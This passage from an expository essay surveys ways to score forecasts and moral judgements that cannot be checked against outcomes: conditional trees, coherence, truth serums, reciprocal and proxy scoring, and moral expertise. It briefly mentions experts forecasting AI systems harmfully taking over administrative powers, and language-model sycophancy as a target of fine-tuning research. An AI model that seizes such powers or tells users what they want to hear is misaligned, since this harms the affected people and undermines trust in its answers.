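Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one of their invented examples, rapid economic growth by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If forecasters typically differ by 10 points in each case, the ratio is about 35/10 = 3.5. In the Red Sox tree, the chance is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

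McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the signs these people suggested into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast the answers to some of these questions and how each answer would change their view of the main question. The researchers measured the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer to each question could be expected to remove. Clara's sign would remove about 13% of hers. The best real question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3%, and most removed far less.

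Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were still on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This means that eight people expected the answers to change their minds more, not that the questions were good at predicting extinction.

The 2030 sign that both experts and superforecasters rated most informative was AI systems taking over administrative powers in harmful ways, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the superforecasters said this would multiply their estimate by 13.4, though one person's strong reaction accounts for much of that. The experts said 1.9. The superforecasters' average would therefore rise from 0.25% to roughly 3%, and the experts' from 16.8% to roughly 32%, so the two groups would still be far apart.

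People also differed widely about which signs matter. For every question, at least one person learned little or nothing from it. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well were poor at predicting which signs the experts would find informative. The researchers included one question because it had ranked in the bottom half, and it came second among the experts' 2030 questions. If close colleagues can't tell which signs would change an expert's mind, probably no one can easily tell which signs precede a catastrophe.

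### When the sign has no real connection

A tree contains a claim that the sign won't test. In 2030 we will learn whether Clara's sign has appeared, but not whether 24% was the right figure to move to. Suppose that the sign has nothing to do with the catastrophe, whose chance is 10% either way. Clara will then be wrong by 14 points if the sign appears and by 6 points if it doesn't. The expected harm to her Brier score on the catastrophe is

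$$0.3\times(0.24-0.10)^2+0.7\times(0.04-0.10)^2=0.0084$$

If the connection is real, someone who ignores the sign and stays at 10% suffers the same harm as someone who trusts a false connection. So a person with no idea whether a connection is real has no reason to prefer changing their estimate by the full amount to not changing it at all. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely, going halfway, to 17% or 7%, would be the sensible compromise.

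A badly chosen sign also leads us to credit the wrong people. If Dan predicts a dozen such signs better than Clara does, that is a reason to trust him about the catastrophe only if the signs are connected with it, or if the same skill works on both. Someone could choose signs in a field they know well, predict them accurately and claim to have been proved right about the catastrophe.

Trees with several layers allow a partial check long before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues typically asked for one sign around 2030, another around 2050 and a third around 2070. If someone says in advance that a sign in 2030 will make another in 2050 three times as likely, people in 2050 can see what happened. A single pair of signs will settle little, because any short record can mislead. Researchers would have to collect such claims across many subjects, including some that will be settled within a few years,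 and see whose predicted connections tend to hold.

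## Scoring judgements that no outcome will settle

People alive in 2100 will be able to check Clara's forecast, but nobody will ever know how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 if their government had ordered everyone to wear masks, or whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. Researchers have two kinds of substitute for the missing outcome, though someone could do well on both and still be wrong. They can compare a person's judgements with one another, which measures how consistent the person's thinking is, or with other people's judgements, which mostly measures how well the person understands what others think.

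### Numbers that don't fit together

Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and expects it to stay there. Over a century, that comes to

$$1-0.99^{100}=0.634$$

or 63.4%. A person who says 1% for the year and 1% for the century has contradicted themselves, and it is worth asking which figure they want to keep. If it is the 1% for the century, their yearly figure should be about 0.01%.

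Forecasts that contradict each other are less accurate than they could be, whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a treaty a 60% chance of surviving the decade and a 60% chance of collapsing. Exactly one of these will happen, so the squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. Forecasts of 50% for each would have given a total of 0.50 either way. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of forecasts that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and gets a better Brier score under every possible outcome.

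We can see why by plotting the two forecasts as the point (0.6, 0.6). The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The sum of the squared errors is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the line, brings the forecast closer to both outcomes, so it reduces the error whichever occurs. We can therefore know, without learning the outcome, that a person's forecasts are worse than they need to be.

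Checking whether estimates are coherent doesn't help us much in choosing between them. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year and 87% a century is as coherent as someone who says 1% and 63%, or someone who says it is impossible.

Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters are more coherent than other people, say that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. But they also cite four studies in which giving more weight to coherent people improved combined forecasts by more than 30% compared with a simple average. These findings are compatible, because even a rough test of coherence can pick out careless or confused people, whose answers count as much as anyone's in a simple average. The simple average is also easy to beat, and the Good Judgment Project's formula did so by using people's past accuracy instead. All of this evidence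 comes from forecasts that could eventually be scored, so anyone who uses coherence to weight opinions about Franz Ferdinand has to assume that it goes with accuracy there too.

### Asking the same question twice

A second internal check is whether a person gives the same answer to the same case. In one study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners read 45 descriptions of real patients and estimated the chance of heart failure. Five of the descriptions appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates of the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, but 13% of the time they were more than 20 points apart.

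This gives a minimum for how wrong the doctors are, even though the researchers couldn't find out what happened to the patients. Suppose each answer is the truth plus a systematic error *b*, which is the same both times, plus a random error with variance *s*². Then

$$\text{average squared gap between the two answers}=2s^2$$

$$\text{average squared error of one answer}=b^2+s^2$$

So the average squared error is at least half the average squared gap between the two answers. If a doctor's two answers typically differ by 14 points, random error alone will put a typical answer about 10 points from the truth. This minimum will be too low if the doctor remembers the first answer and repeats it. The systematic error *b* cancels out when we subtract one answer from the other, so this check can't detect it.

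A person can be perfectly consistent by saying 50% every time. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed an index that also rewards discrimination:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{variance between a judge's answers to different cases}}{\text{variance between the judge's answers to the same case}}$$

Statisticians use the same ratio to test whether several groups differ. The invented doctors below each see three patients twice. The patients' true chances of heart failure are 25%, 50% and 75%.

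| | Patient at 25% | Patient at 50% | Patient at 75% | Index | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 20%, 30% | 45%, 55% | 70%, 80% | 25 | 5 points |
| Gus | 80%, 70% | 55%, 45% | 30%, 20% | 25 | 41 points |
| Hana | 5%, 45% | 30%, 70% | 55%, 95% | 1.6 | 20 points |

Gus has the scale backwards and thinks the sickest patient is the healthiest, but he gets the same index as Fay and a far better one than Hana, who is right on average. The main flaw of the index is that a judge can score very well while being consistently wrong, as an astrologer who carefully follows a textbook would.

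Mellers and colleagues cite a study of experienced golfers in which an index combining consistency and discrimination closely tracked putting accuracy. Golfers see where every ball goes, so experienced ones have had plenty of chances to correct a systematic error such as putting to the left. Once those errors are gone, the remaining error is mostly random, and the index can measure it. People who make untestable claims have had no such correction, so a high index is little reason to believe them, though a low one is still a good reason to doubt them.

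### A truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the Bayesian truth serum, a way of scoring people against one another. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The organiser scores both the answer and the prediction.

The information score depends on how the chosen answer did compared with the predictions. The organiser takes the share of people who chose it, divides this by the geometric mean of the predicted shares (multiply all *n* predictions together and take the *n*th root), and takes the natural logarithm:

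$$\text{information score}=\ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{geometric mean of predicted shares}}$$

If 40% of people chose an answer and predictions of that share averaged 25%, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. If the predictions averaged 40%, the score is 0, and if they averaged 50%, it is −0.22.

The prediction score rewards people for predicting the shares well:

$$\text{prediction score}=\sum_k x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{x_k}$$

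Here *x* is the actual share for answer *k* and *y* is the person's prediction of it. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero. A person's total is their information score plus a weight chosen by the organiser times their prediction score. With a weight of 1, everyone's totals add up to zero, so any gain for one respondent is a loss for the others.

Prelec's reason for rewarding answers that are more common than expected is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of how common it is. Suppose historians study new documents and say whether the First World War would have happened even if Franz Ferdinand had survived. They all know in advance that the documents will convince either 60% or 20% of them that it would, and they think these two possibilities equally likely. A historian who is convinced should put the chance that the figure is 60% at 0.6/(0.6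 + 0.2), or 75%, and so expect 50% of the others to be convinced. An unconvinced historian should put it at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third, and so expect 33% to be convinced.

The convinced historian therefore expects "yes" to be more common than people predict on average, because the unconvinced will underestimate it. The unconvinced historian expects the same of "no". The table shows the information scores each should expect if everyone else answers honestly.

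| | For answering "yes" | For answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced historian | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Unconvinced historian | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both people score best by saying what they think, but this only gives them a reason to be honest and doesn't test whether they are right. A historian taken in by a forged diary will score as well as one who read a real diary, provided the forgery convinced as many people as the real one did.

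The argument also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and changes them in the same way. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and points out that people in real datasets often start from very different beliefs. A group that colludes can also earn at least as much as an honest one.

### Does it work on people?

Lehmann considers the evidence for most of these methods sparse and weak. One reason is that researchers who use the truth serum usually don't explain it and just tell people that they will earn most by being truthful, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This does seem to work. In a 2013 study, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the gift was hypothetical, while people whose gift was real gave 44%. A third group, whose gift was also hypothetical but who were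 told that honesty paid, said 47%. The result would probably have been much the same if the researchers had discarded the scores.

Another experiment in the same study is better evidence for the scores themselves. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They weren't told that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their scores after each answer and claimed to recognise fewer invented items as they went on.

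The scores can also be bizarre when the answers have a natural order. In a study of long-term energy prices, experts chose ranges for the future price of oil in Australia. Those who predicted a rise of 11% to 25% got a high score, as did those who predicted more than 50%, but those who predicted a rise in between got a negative score. No outcome could make the middle forecast less accurate than both of the others, so these scores can't have measured accuracy.

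Related methods have had mixed results. In a 2014 experiment on peer prediction, which pays people when their reports help to predict someone else's, the players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people who got a flat fee were more truthful. But reporting what they had seen took no effort in that game, and tying pay to answers may matter more when the answer takes work. In a 2025 experiment on "peer betting", people guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could first do an unpaid chore to get a clue. Those whose pay depended on the right answer did the most chores, followed by those who bet on other people's answers, and then those on a flat fee. People who did more chores were more accurate.

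AI developers have also begun to use the truth serum. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts Prelec's score to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear. The method compares 64 responses at a time, and has to cancel out the small unearned bonus each response gets from counting towards the popularity of its own answer.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

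The same two questions can also be used to choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than the group had predicted. The method chooses this "surprisingly popular" answer, which in this case was correct.

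Prelec and colleagues explain this by imagining two worlds. In the real one, 60% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In the other, where it is the capital, 90% think so. Someone who knows both figures but not which world is real will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, will be below that prediction, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

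Asking people how confident they are is not a good alternative. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions on which perfectly rational people would vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence, although the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Only their predictions of how other people will vote differ between the two questions.

The surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of works of art. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knows that most art is cheap, so a majority vote counts that knowledge once for every voter. The method corrected for this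 by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

Lehmann is less impressed, because few forecasting researchers would use a majority vote as the standard to beat. One later study repeated the original result, but its own tests found no significant improvement over majority voting, and three other studies found little advantage over simpler methods.

The method needs a minority that knows something and also knows that others don't. If nobody in the room has heard of Harrisburg, "yes" will win. And a minority with a shared delusion can look much like one with inside information. Suppose that 94% of people say astronauts landed on the Moon, and on average expect 98% to agree. The other 6% say it was a hoax, but realise they are unusual and expect 90% to disagree with them. The average prediction for "landed" is then

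$$0.94\times98\%+0.06\times90\%=97.5\%$$

The actual share is 94%, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the landing was a hoax. The method fails here because most people don't know how common the conspiracy theory is, whereas in the two-worlds example everyone knew how many people would be wrong.

### Predicting the other team

The truth serum works only with a list of possible answers, which is awkward for probabilities and death tolls. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a simpler method. It splits accurate forecasters into two teams that can't talk to each other, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. People who expect the other team to work out the best answer should try to work it out too. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk used this method for questions that will take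 decades to settle.

In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues tested it on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win $100 for being closest to the outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes in a lottery.

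| | People | Typical error | Typical time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's own figure isn't zero because it is a median, and a few very bad forecasters pull up the average. The two groups with an incentive to be accurate did equally well, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, those paid for matching outcomes did slightly better.

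This is good evidence that the method can motivate people as well as an outcome can. It's weaker evidence that the method will work as Karger and colleagues want to use it, with two teams of equals. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of people they knew to be better forecasters, so those forecasts were a natural stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters themselves were paid to match the outcomes, an incentive that nobody in either team has on a question that no outcome will settle.

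The second study used two teams. In August 2020, two dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

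Later research agreed with some of the forecasters' ranking, including that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do relatively little. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they described was stricter than most real American ones. The forecasters also underestimated deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, compared with nearly 379,000 reported. For 2021 it was about 110,000, compared with nearly 317,000 reported by the end of September.

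The two teams couldn't talk, but they could read the same epidemiological models and the same newspapers. Any forecaster who had expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would probably have earned a smaller bonus than one who went along with 280,000. (The forecasters had allowed for this possibility, since 379,000 was close to the figure they gave a 25% chance of exceeding.)

### How a group can reward its own mistake

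Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical argument that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. They note that forecasters might still all settle on a lazy answer, such as zero, because they are scored only on matching the other team. One remedy is to make sure everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work. Forecasters might also ignore information that they expect the other team to lack, such as an article in an obscure language. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But one person who finds it won't move the team's median without persuading the others.

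Bias is a harder problem. Suppose two teams of ten people forecast a catastrophe whose real chance is 10%. Nineteen of the twenty rely on a book that puts the chance at 1% because its author made an arithmetic error. Ida, the twentieth, notices the error.

| | Forecast | Penalty for distance from the other team's median | Expected penalty for distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 10% | 0.0081 | 0 |
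| Everyone else | 1% | 0 | 0.0081 |

The last column shows how much worse a person should expect to do on the Brier score than someone who knew the real chance. The peer score ranks the forecasters in exactly the wrong order. Ida would do better to say 1% and keep the correction to herself, so the organisers would never learn about the slip. If the teams had to publish their reasoning and could then revise their forecasts, she could point out the slip and everyone could correct it, but that would make the teams less independent.

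The score would still correctly rank Ida above Jack, who says 60%, because the other team's median of 1% is much closer to her forecast than to his. In general, scoring two people against a group ranks them correctly if the group's forecast and the real chance are on the same side of the midpoint between their two forecasts. For Ida and Jack, the midpoint is 35%, and both the group's 1% and the real chance of 10% are below it. For Ida and someone who says 1%, the midpoint is 5.5%, so the group's forecast is below it but the real chance is above it. We can therefore use peer scores to identify wild forecasts even when the group is somewhat wrong, but not to settle a disagreement smaller than the group's own error.

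### How well the crowd stands in for the outcome

Researchers have checked how much this matters by scoring people against a crowd on questions that did eventually settle. The simplest measure is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's. Another, which Himmelstein (2021) described in a talk, is the person's expected Brier score if the crowd's probabilities were correct. Both measures give the same ranking of people who answer the same questions. If the crowd's forecast is *c*, the second measure equals the first plus *c*(1 − *c*), which is the same for everyone.

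In data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*) found that scoring forecasts against the crowd's estimate was competitive with scoring them against outcomes when there were few questions. This makes sense because a single outcome, which can only be 0 or 1, is a very noisy guide to a probability, whereas a crowd's estimate of 10% may be only a little wrong.

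A 2023 study combined both kinds of score, judging forecasters against outcomes on questions that had been settled and against the crowd on the rest. The combined score identified skilled forecasters better than their past results alone, especially early on. But Lehmann notes that the crowd-based scores predicted later accuracy extremely well in one of the study's two datasets and hardly at all in the other, and that the paper doesn't explain why.

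*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the idea to language models. It scores each model against the combined forecast of other models, after moving that forecast closer to 0 or 1, and reports that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on outcomes. But models that learned from much of the same text could easily share errors, and a strong correlation on short-run questions doesn't show how often they do so on questions about the distant future.

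*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) tries to find a better stand-in for the missing outcome than the average member of the crowd. People in its market make predictions one after another, and the market may close at random after each one. Most participants are then paid according to how close they came to the final prediction, because the last person has seen everybody else's reports and so should know the most. In an earlier test of a similar market, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as people in an ordinary prediction market did. However, many of them failed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may not have realised that their market was unusual. Each of them also saw balls drawn from the real urn, and the market would have closed in the same way if they had all seen balls from the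 wrong one.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is evidence for a claim if people would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. Suppose two teams each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both answer yes to the same question. How strongly their agreement supports "yes" depends on how they reached their answers.

| How the teams reached their answers | Chance both say yes if it's true | Chance both say yes if it's false | Odds in favour of yes |
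|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 |
| Half the time, from one shared source | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 |
| Always from one shared source | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| They would say yes whatever the truth | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the third row, the second team adds nothing, because a single team that is right 80% of the time already gives odds of 4 to 1. As with the formula for shared errors, how people came to agree matters more than how many of them agree.

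Agreement is most convincing when it comes from methods that would have gone wrong in different ways. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They were based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and nearly all gave about the same number. A mistake about the sky would not have affected the measurements of radioactivity, so the match was hard to explain unless molecules were real.

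The agreement between the COVID-19 teams is much weaker evidence than this, because they used the same kinds of sources and were paid to match each other. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though on average the difference was only about 15%. To judge how strong this evidence is, we would want to know what each team thought before it knew about the bonus and which models it relied on.

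In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say that people should treat peer scores "warily", and trust them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that can be checked. For every long-range question, they suggest asking forecasters both what will happen and what the other team will say. Once some questions are resolved, researchers can see whether the forecasters who predict the other team well also predict events well. They would have to assume that the same relationship holds for questions that are never resolved.

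## Whether moral and philosophical judgement can have a track record

Some forecasting questions will never be settled, but they usually resemble others that will be, so researchers can look for people who do well on the questions they can score. They can't score answers to moral questions this way, because no event will show whether abortion, for example, is wrong. It is therefore hard to say what a good record on moral questions would consist of, or how an outsider could recognise one.

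### Recognising a moral expert

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath raises a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes. It seems sensible to take a mycologist's word that a mushroom is poisonous. It seems odder to give up meat only because a wise friend says that eating it is wrong, when you can't say what is wrong with it yourself. If there are moral facts, as there are facts about mushrooms, why should trusting the friend seem odd?

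One answer concerns track records, and has three steps:

1. We can tell that a weather forecaster is reliable because we can find out whether it rained without asking the forecaster.
2. We have no such way to find out whether a moral claim is true. We can only compare it with other moral opinions, our own or somebody else's.
3. So we can't pick out a moral expert in the way we pick out a good forecaster.

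McGrath thinks the puzzle is formidable and does not claim to have a definitive solution. The argument also leaves open whether there are moral experts, since some people may be right about ethics nearly all the time without anyone being able to tell who they are.

A related difficulty is the "credentials problem". Anyone who needs a moral expert doesn't already know the right answer, and so can't tell whether the expert's advice is correct. Most of us can't judge a plumber's reasoning, but we can see whether the tap still drips. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, who named the problem, also thinks that a moral expert has to know the best moral theory. This requirement makes experts even harder to find, because philosophers disagree about which theory is best. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* denies that the competence of ethicists who advise hospitals depends on knowing the best theory,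 since colleagues in the same department can hold different theories.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the puzzle differently. People are suspicious of deferring to anyone no better placed than they are, and on moral questions an adviser usually seems to be an equal. If they are right about that, there may be few moral experts. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral expertise with virtue and concern for others, and give less weight to training than they do for other experts. Participants suggested professional judges as examples, but the judges did not claim these qualities and had little faith that moral expertise exists.

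### Marking other people by our own answers

How often we agree with moral thinkers is a poor measure of their judgement. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) shows why by imagining two friends who watch a long series of horse races and judge who won, but never learn the results. At first, each thinks the other is an equally good judge. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% sure of being right. After 20 disagreements, this friend should be about 95% sure of having been right more often than the other, and after 100, almost certain. But their disagreements alone are no evidence of who is the better judge.

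Elga concludes that people who rate each other as equals should give each other's verdicts equal weight. A person can rate someone else lower only for reasons that don't depend on the disputed question. Such reasons are easy to find for a multiplication problem, because one friend may have a better record at arithmetic or have drunk too much.

Someone's reliability on abortion is harder to judge. Suppose Kate and Laura are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, and also about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter. Kate can set aside her own reasoning about abortion and still expect Laura to get it wrong, because she thinks Laura is wrong about these related questions, and Laura can reason the same way about Kate.

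Elga thinks that if Kate set aside the whole group of questions, she would have too little left to rate Laura by. Kate may know that Laura is excellent at mathematics, but whether mathematicians are good at ethics is partly an ethical question. Kate will expect good forecasters to have an advantage in ethics if she thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, but she may see no connection if she thinks acting rightly means obeying God. So there is no neutral way to estimate ρ, the correlation between skill in two fields, when one of the fields is ethics.

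The problem is less serious when people disagree about fewer things. If Kate and Laura agreed on most moral and political questions and differed only on abortion and a few related ones, they would have enough common ground to rate each other's judgement. Elga thinks that Kate should then take Laura's disagreement seriously, and that most people give their opponents' opinions too little weight.

### Facts inside moral claims

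One objection to the first step of the argument is that we don't always need an independent check. Nobody can check the human senses as a whole without using them, and mathematicians check proofs by doing more mathematics. But mathematicians usually end up agreeing, while moral philosophers often don't. The lack of an independent check matters when capable people disagree and we want to know whom to trust.

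The second step is weaker, because many moral claims depend on facts we can check. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* points out that many ethical uncertainties in hospitals are really about whether a patient is in pain, is able to make decisions, or still wants what an old document says. If an ethicist keeps getting these wrong, we have a reason to distrust their conclusions, whatever moral theory is correct.

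In about 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime. He examined the harms it was supposed to do and rejected the usual claims. He answered the claim that it made men weak by pointing to the soldiers of ancient Greece and Rome. He answered the claim that it would reduce the population by arguing that, by the same reasoning, the law should punish monks even more severely.

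Bentham's reply about monks tests whether his opponents' argument is consistent, and could show that it is bad without any new facts. His reply about soldiers is factual, as was the fear it answered. Parliament legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and there is no sign that this made men there weaker. Bentham was therefore right about a factual claim his opponents had used as a reason. But someone who thought sex between men was wrong in itself, whatever its effects, could accept all his facts and still disagree with him.

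### Marking the dead

A bolder check is to judge past thinkers on moral questions that most people now agree about, such as slavery, much as investors test a strategy on old prices. Bentham does well by this test, because he argued for decriminalising homosexuality more than 180 years before Parliament acted. His essay had little influence on the change, since it was not published in full until 1978.

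One striking success doesn't establish a track record. Bentham also planned to confine beggars in privately run workhouses and thought torture could sometimes be justified, and few people now admire him for either. A thinker can also be right about some things just by disagreeing with everyone. Someone in 1785 who rejected every respectable moral opinion would have been right by today's standards about slavery and votes for women, but would also have approved of murder. To show good judgement, a person has to reject the mistaken opinions and keep the sound ones, which is the moral equivalent of discrimination in forecasting.

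Another problem is that whether a moral judgement is marked right depends on who marks it and when. In 1885, a hundred years after Bentham's essay, Parliament made it easier to prosecute men for having sex with each other, so a Victorian examiner would have marked him wrong. Examiners in the dozens of countries that still ban sex between men would do the same today. By contrast, whether it rained in London on a particular Tuesday doesn't depend on anyone's later opinion.

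Elga discusses how much people should trust their own past opinions. People whose views have changed gradually should give their old opinions a lot of weight, because they still agree with their former selves about most things. After a religious conversion, people think their former selves were wrong about a whole group of questions, and their former selves would have thought the same of them. A society whose morals have changed that much can't show that its new views are better just by judging the old ones wrong.

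How strongly later agreement supports a moral view depends on how people came to agree, as it does with agreement between forecasters. If moral opinion changes the way fashions in clothes do, Bentham's success shows only that he held certain opinions before most people did. Someone, perhaps an advertiser, could even be good at predicting moral change without knowing anything about right and wrong.

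We can look at why people changed their minds. Slave owners profited from slavery, and its defenders relied on false claims about the abilities of Africans. Many readers turned against it after learning what it was like from people who had been enslaved, such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass. We can recognise that profit and ignorance distort judgement without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. The reasons for the change are therefore evidence that people learned something, rather than that opinion drifted. This argument still assumes that the suffering of enslaved people matters, but Kate and Laura both accept that.

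So Kate and Laura could use slavery as a shared test of moral thinkers and methods, but they would probably disagree about how to apply the results. Both sides of the abortion debate may compare themselves to abolitionists, opponents because they see themselves as protecting human beings whom the law has excluded, and supporters because they see themselves as defending people's right to control their own bodies. Whether having been right about slavery makes a thinker more credible on abortion depends on which comparison is better, and that is close to what Kate and Laura were already arguing about.

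### The order of the questions

Researchers can also test moral judgement much as they tested the doctors who saw the same patient twice. They change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. Philosophers are a good group to test because they practise judging imaginary cases.

In a famous case that psychologists Cushman and others call Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people think pushing is worse. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, the idea that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

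Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

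Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or "Drop" from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, you pull a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The researchers told half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

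On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second. Push and Drop changed less, from 5.5 to 5.2 and from 4.8 to 4.3. The order therefore affected how many people saw no moral difference between the two cases:

| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
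| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order did not clearly affect philosophers less than other academics. It appears to have affected ethics specialists the most, but the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance. People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected the 20% of philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues and the 40% who said their opinions had been stable beforehand.

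Philosophers and non-philosophers chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described how many would be saved, 32% did, although the numbers were equivalent. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Since the wording was assigned at random, it must have determined the answers of at least roughly 47% of the philosophers (79 minus 32).

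One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the wording relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second problem people saw just as much, but its effect there was smaller. The order effect is easier to defend. Someone who condemns Push, then notices that Switch is similar and condemns that too, may be reasoning well. But someone who starts from Switch can reason equally well and reach a different opinion, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

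The second study did not replicate one of the 2012 findings, as the order of the cases made no clear difference to how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% with Switch first, 62% with Switch second). However, 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' verdicts on cases, but mixed evidence that they affect the principles philosophers hold.

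### The case for philosophers

Before anyone had tested philosophers, many of them answered experiments on laypeople with the "expertise defence". Timothy Williamson was one of its main supporters. The defence holds that philosophers, like lawyers and mathematicians, have trained their judgement, so laypeople's mistakes don't discredit it, just as students' mistaken intuitions about falling objects don't discredit physics.

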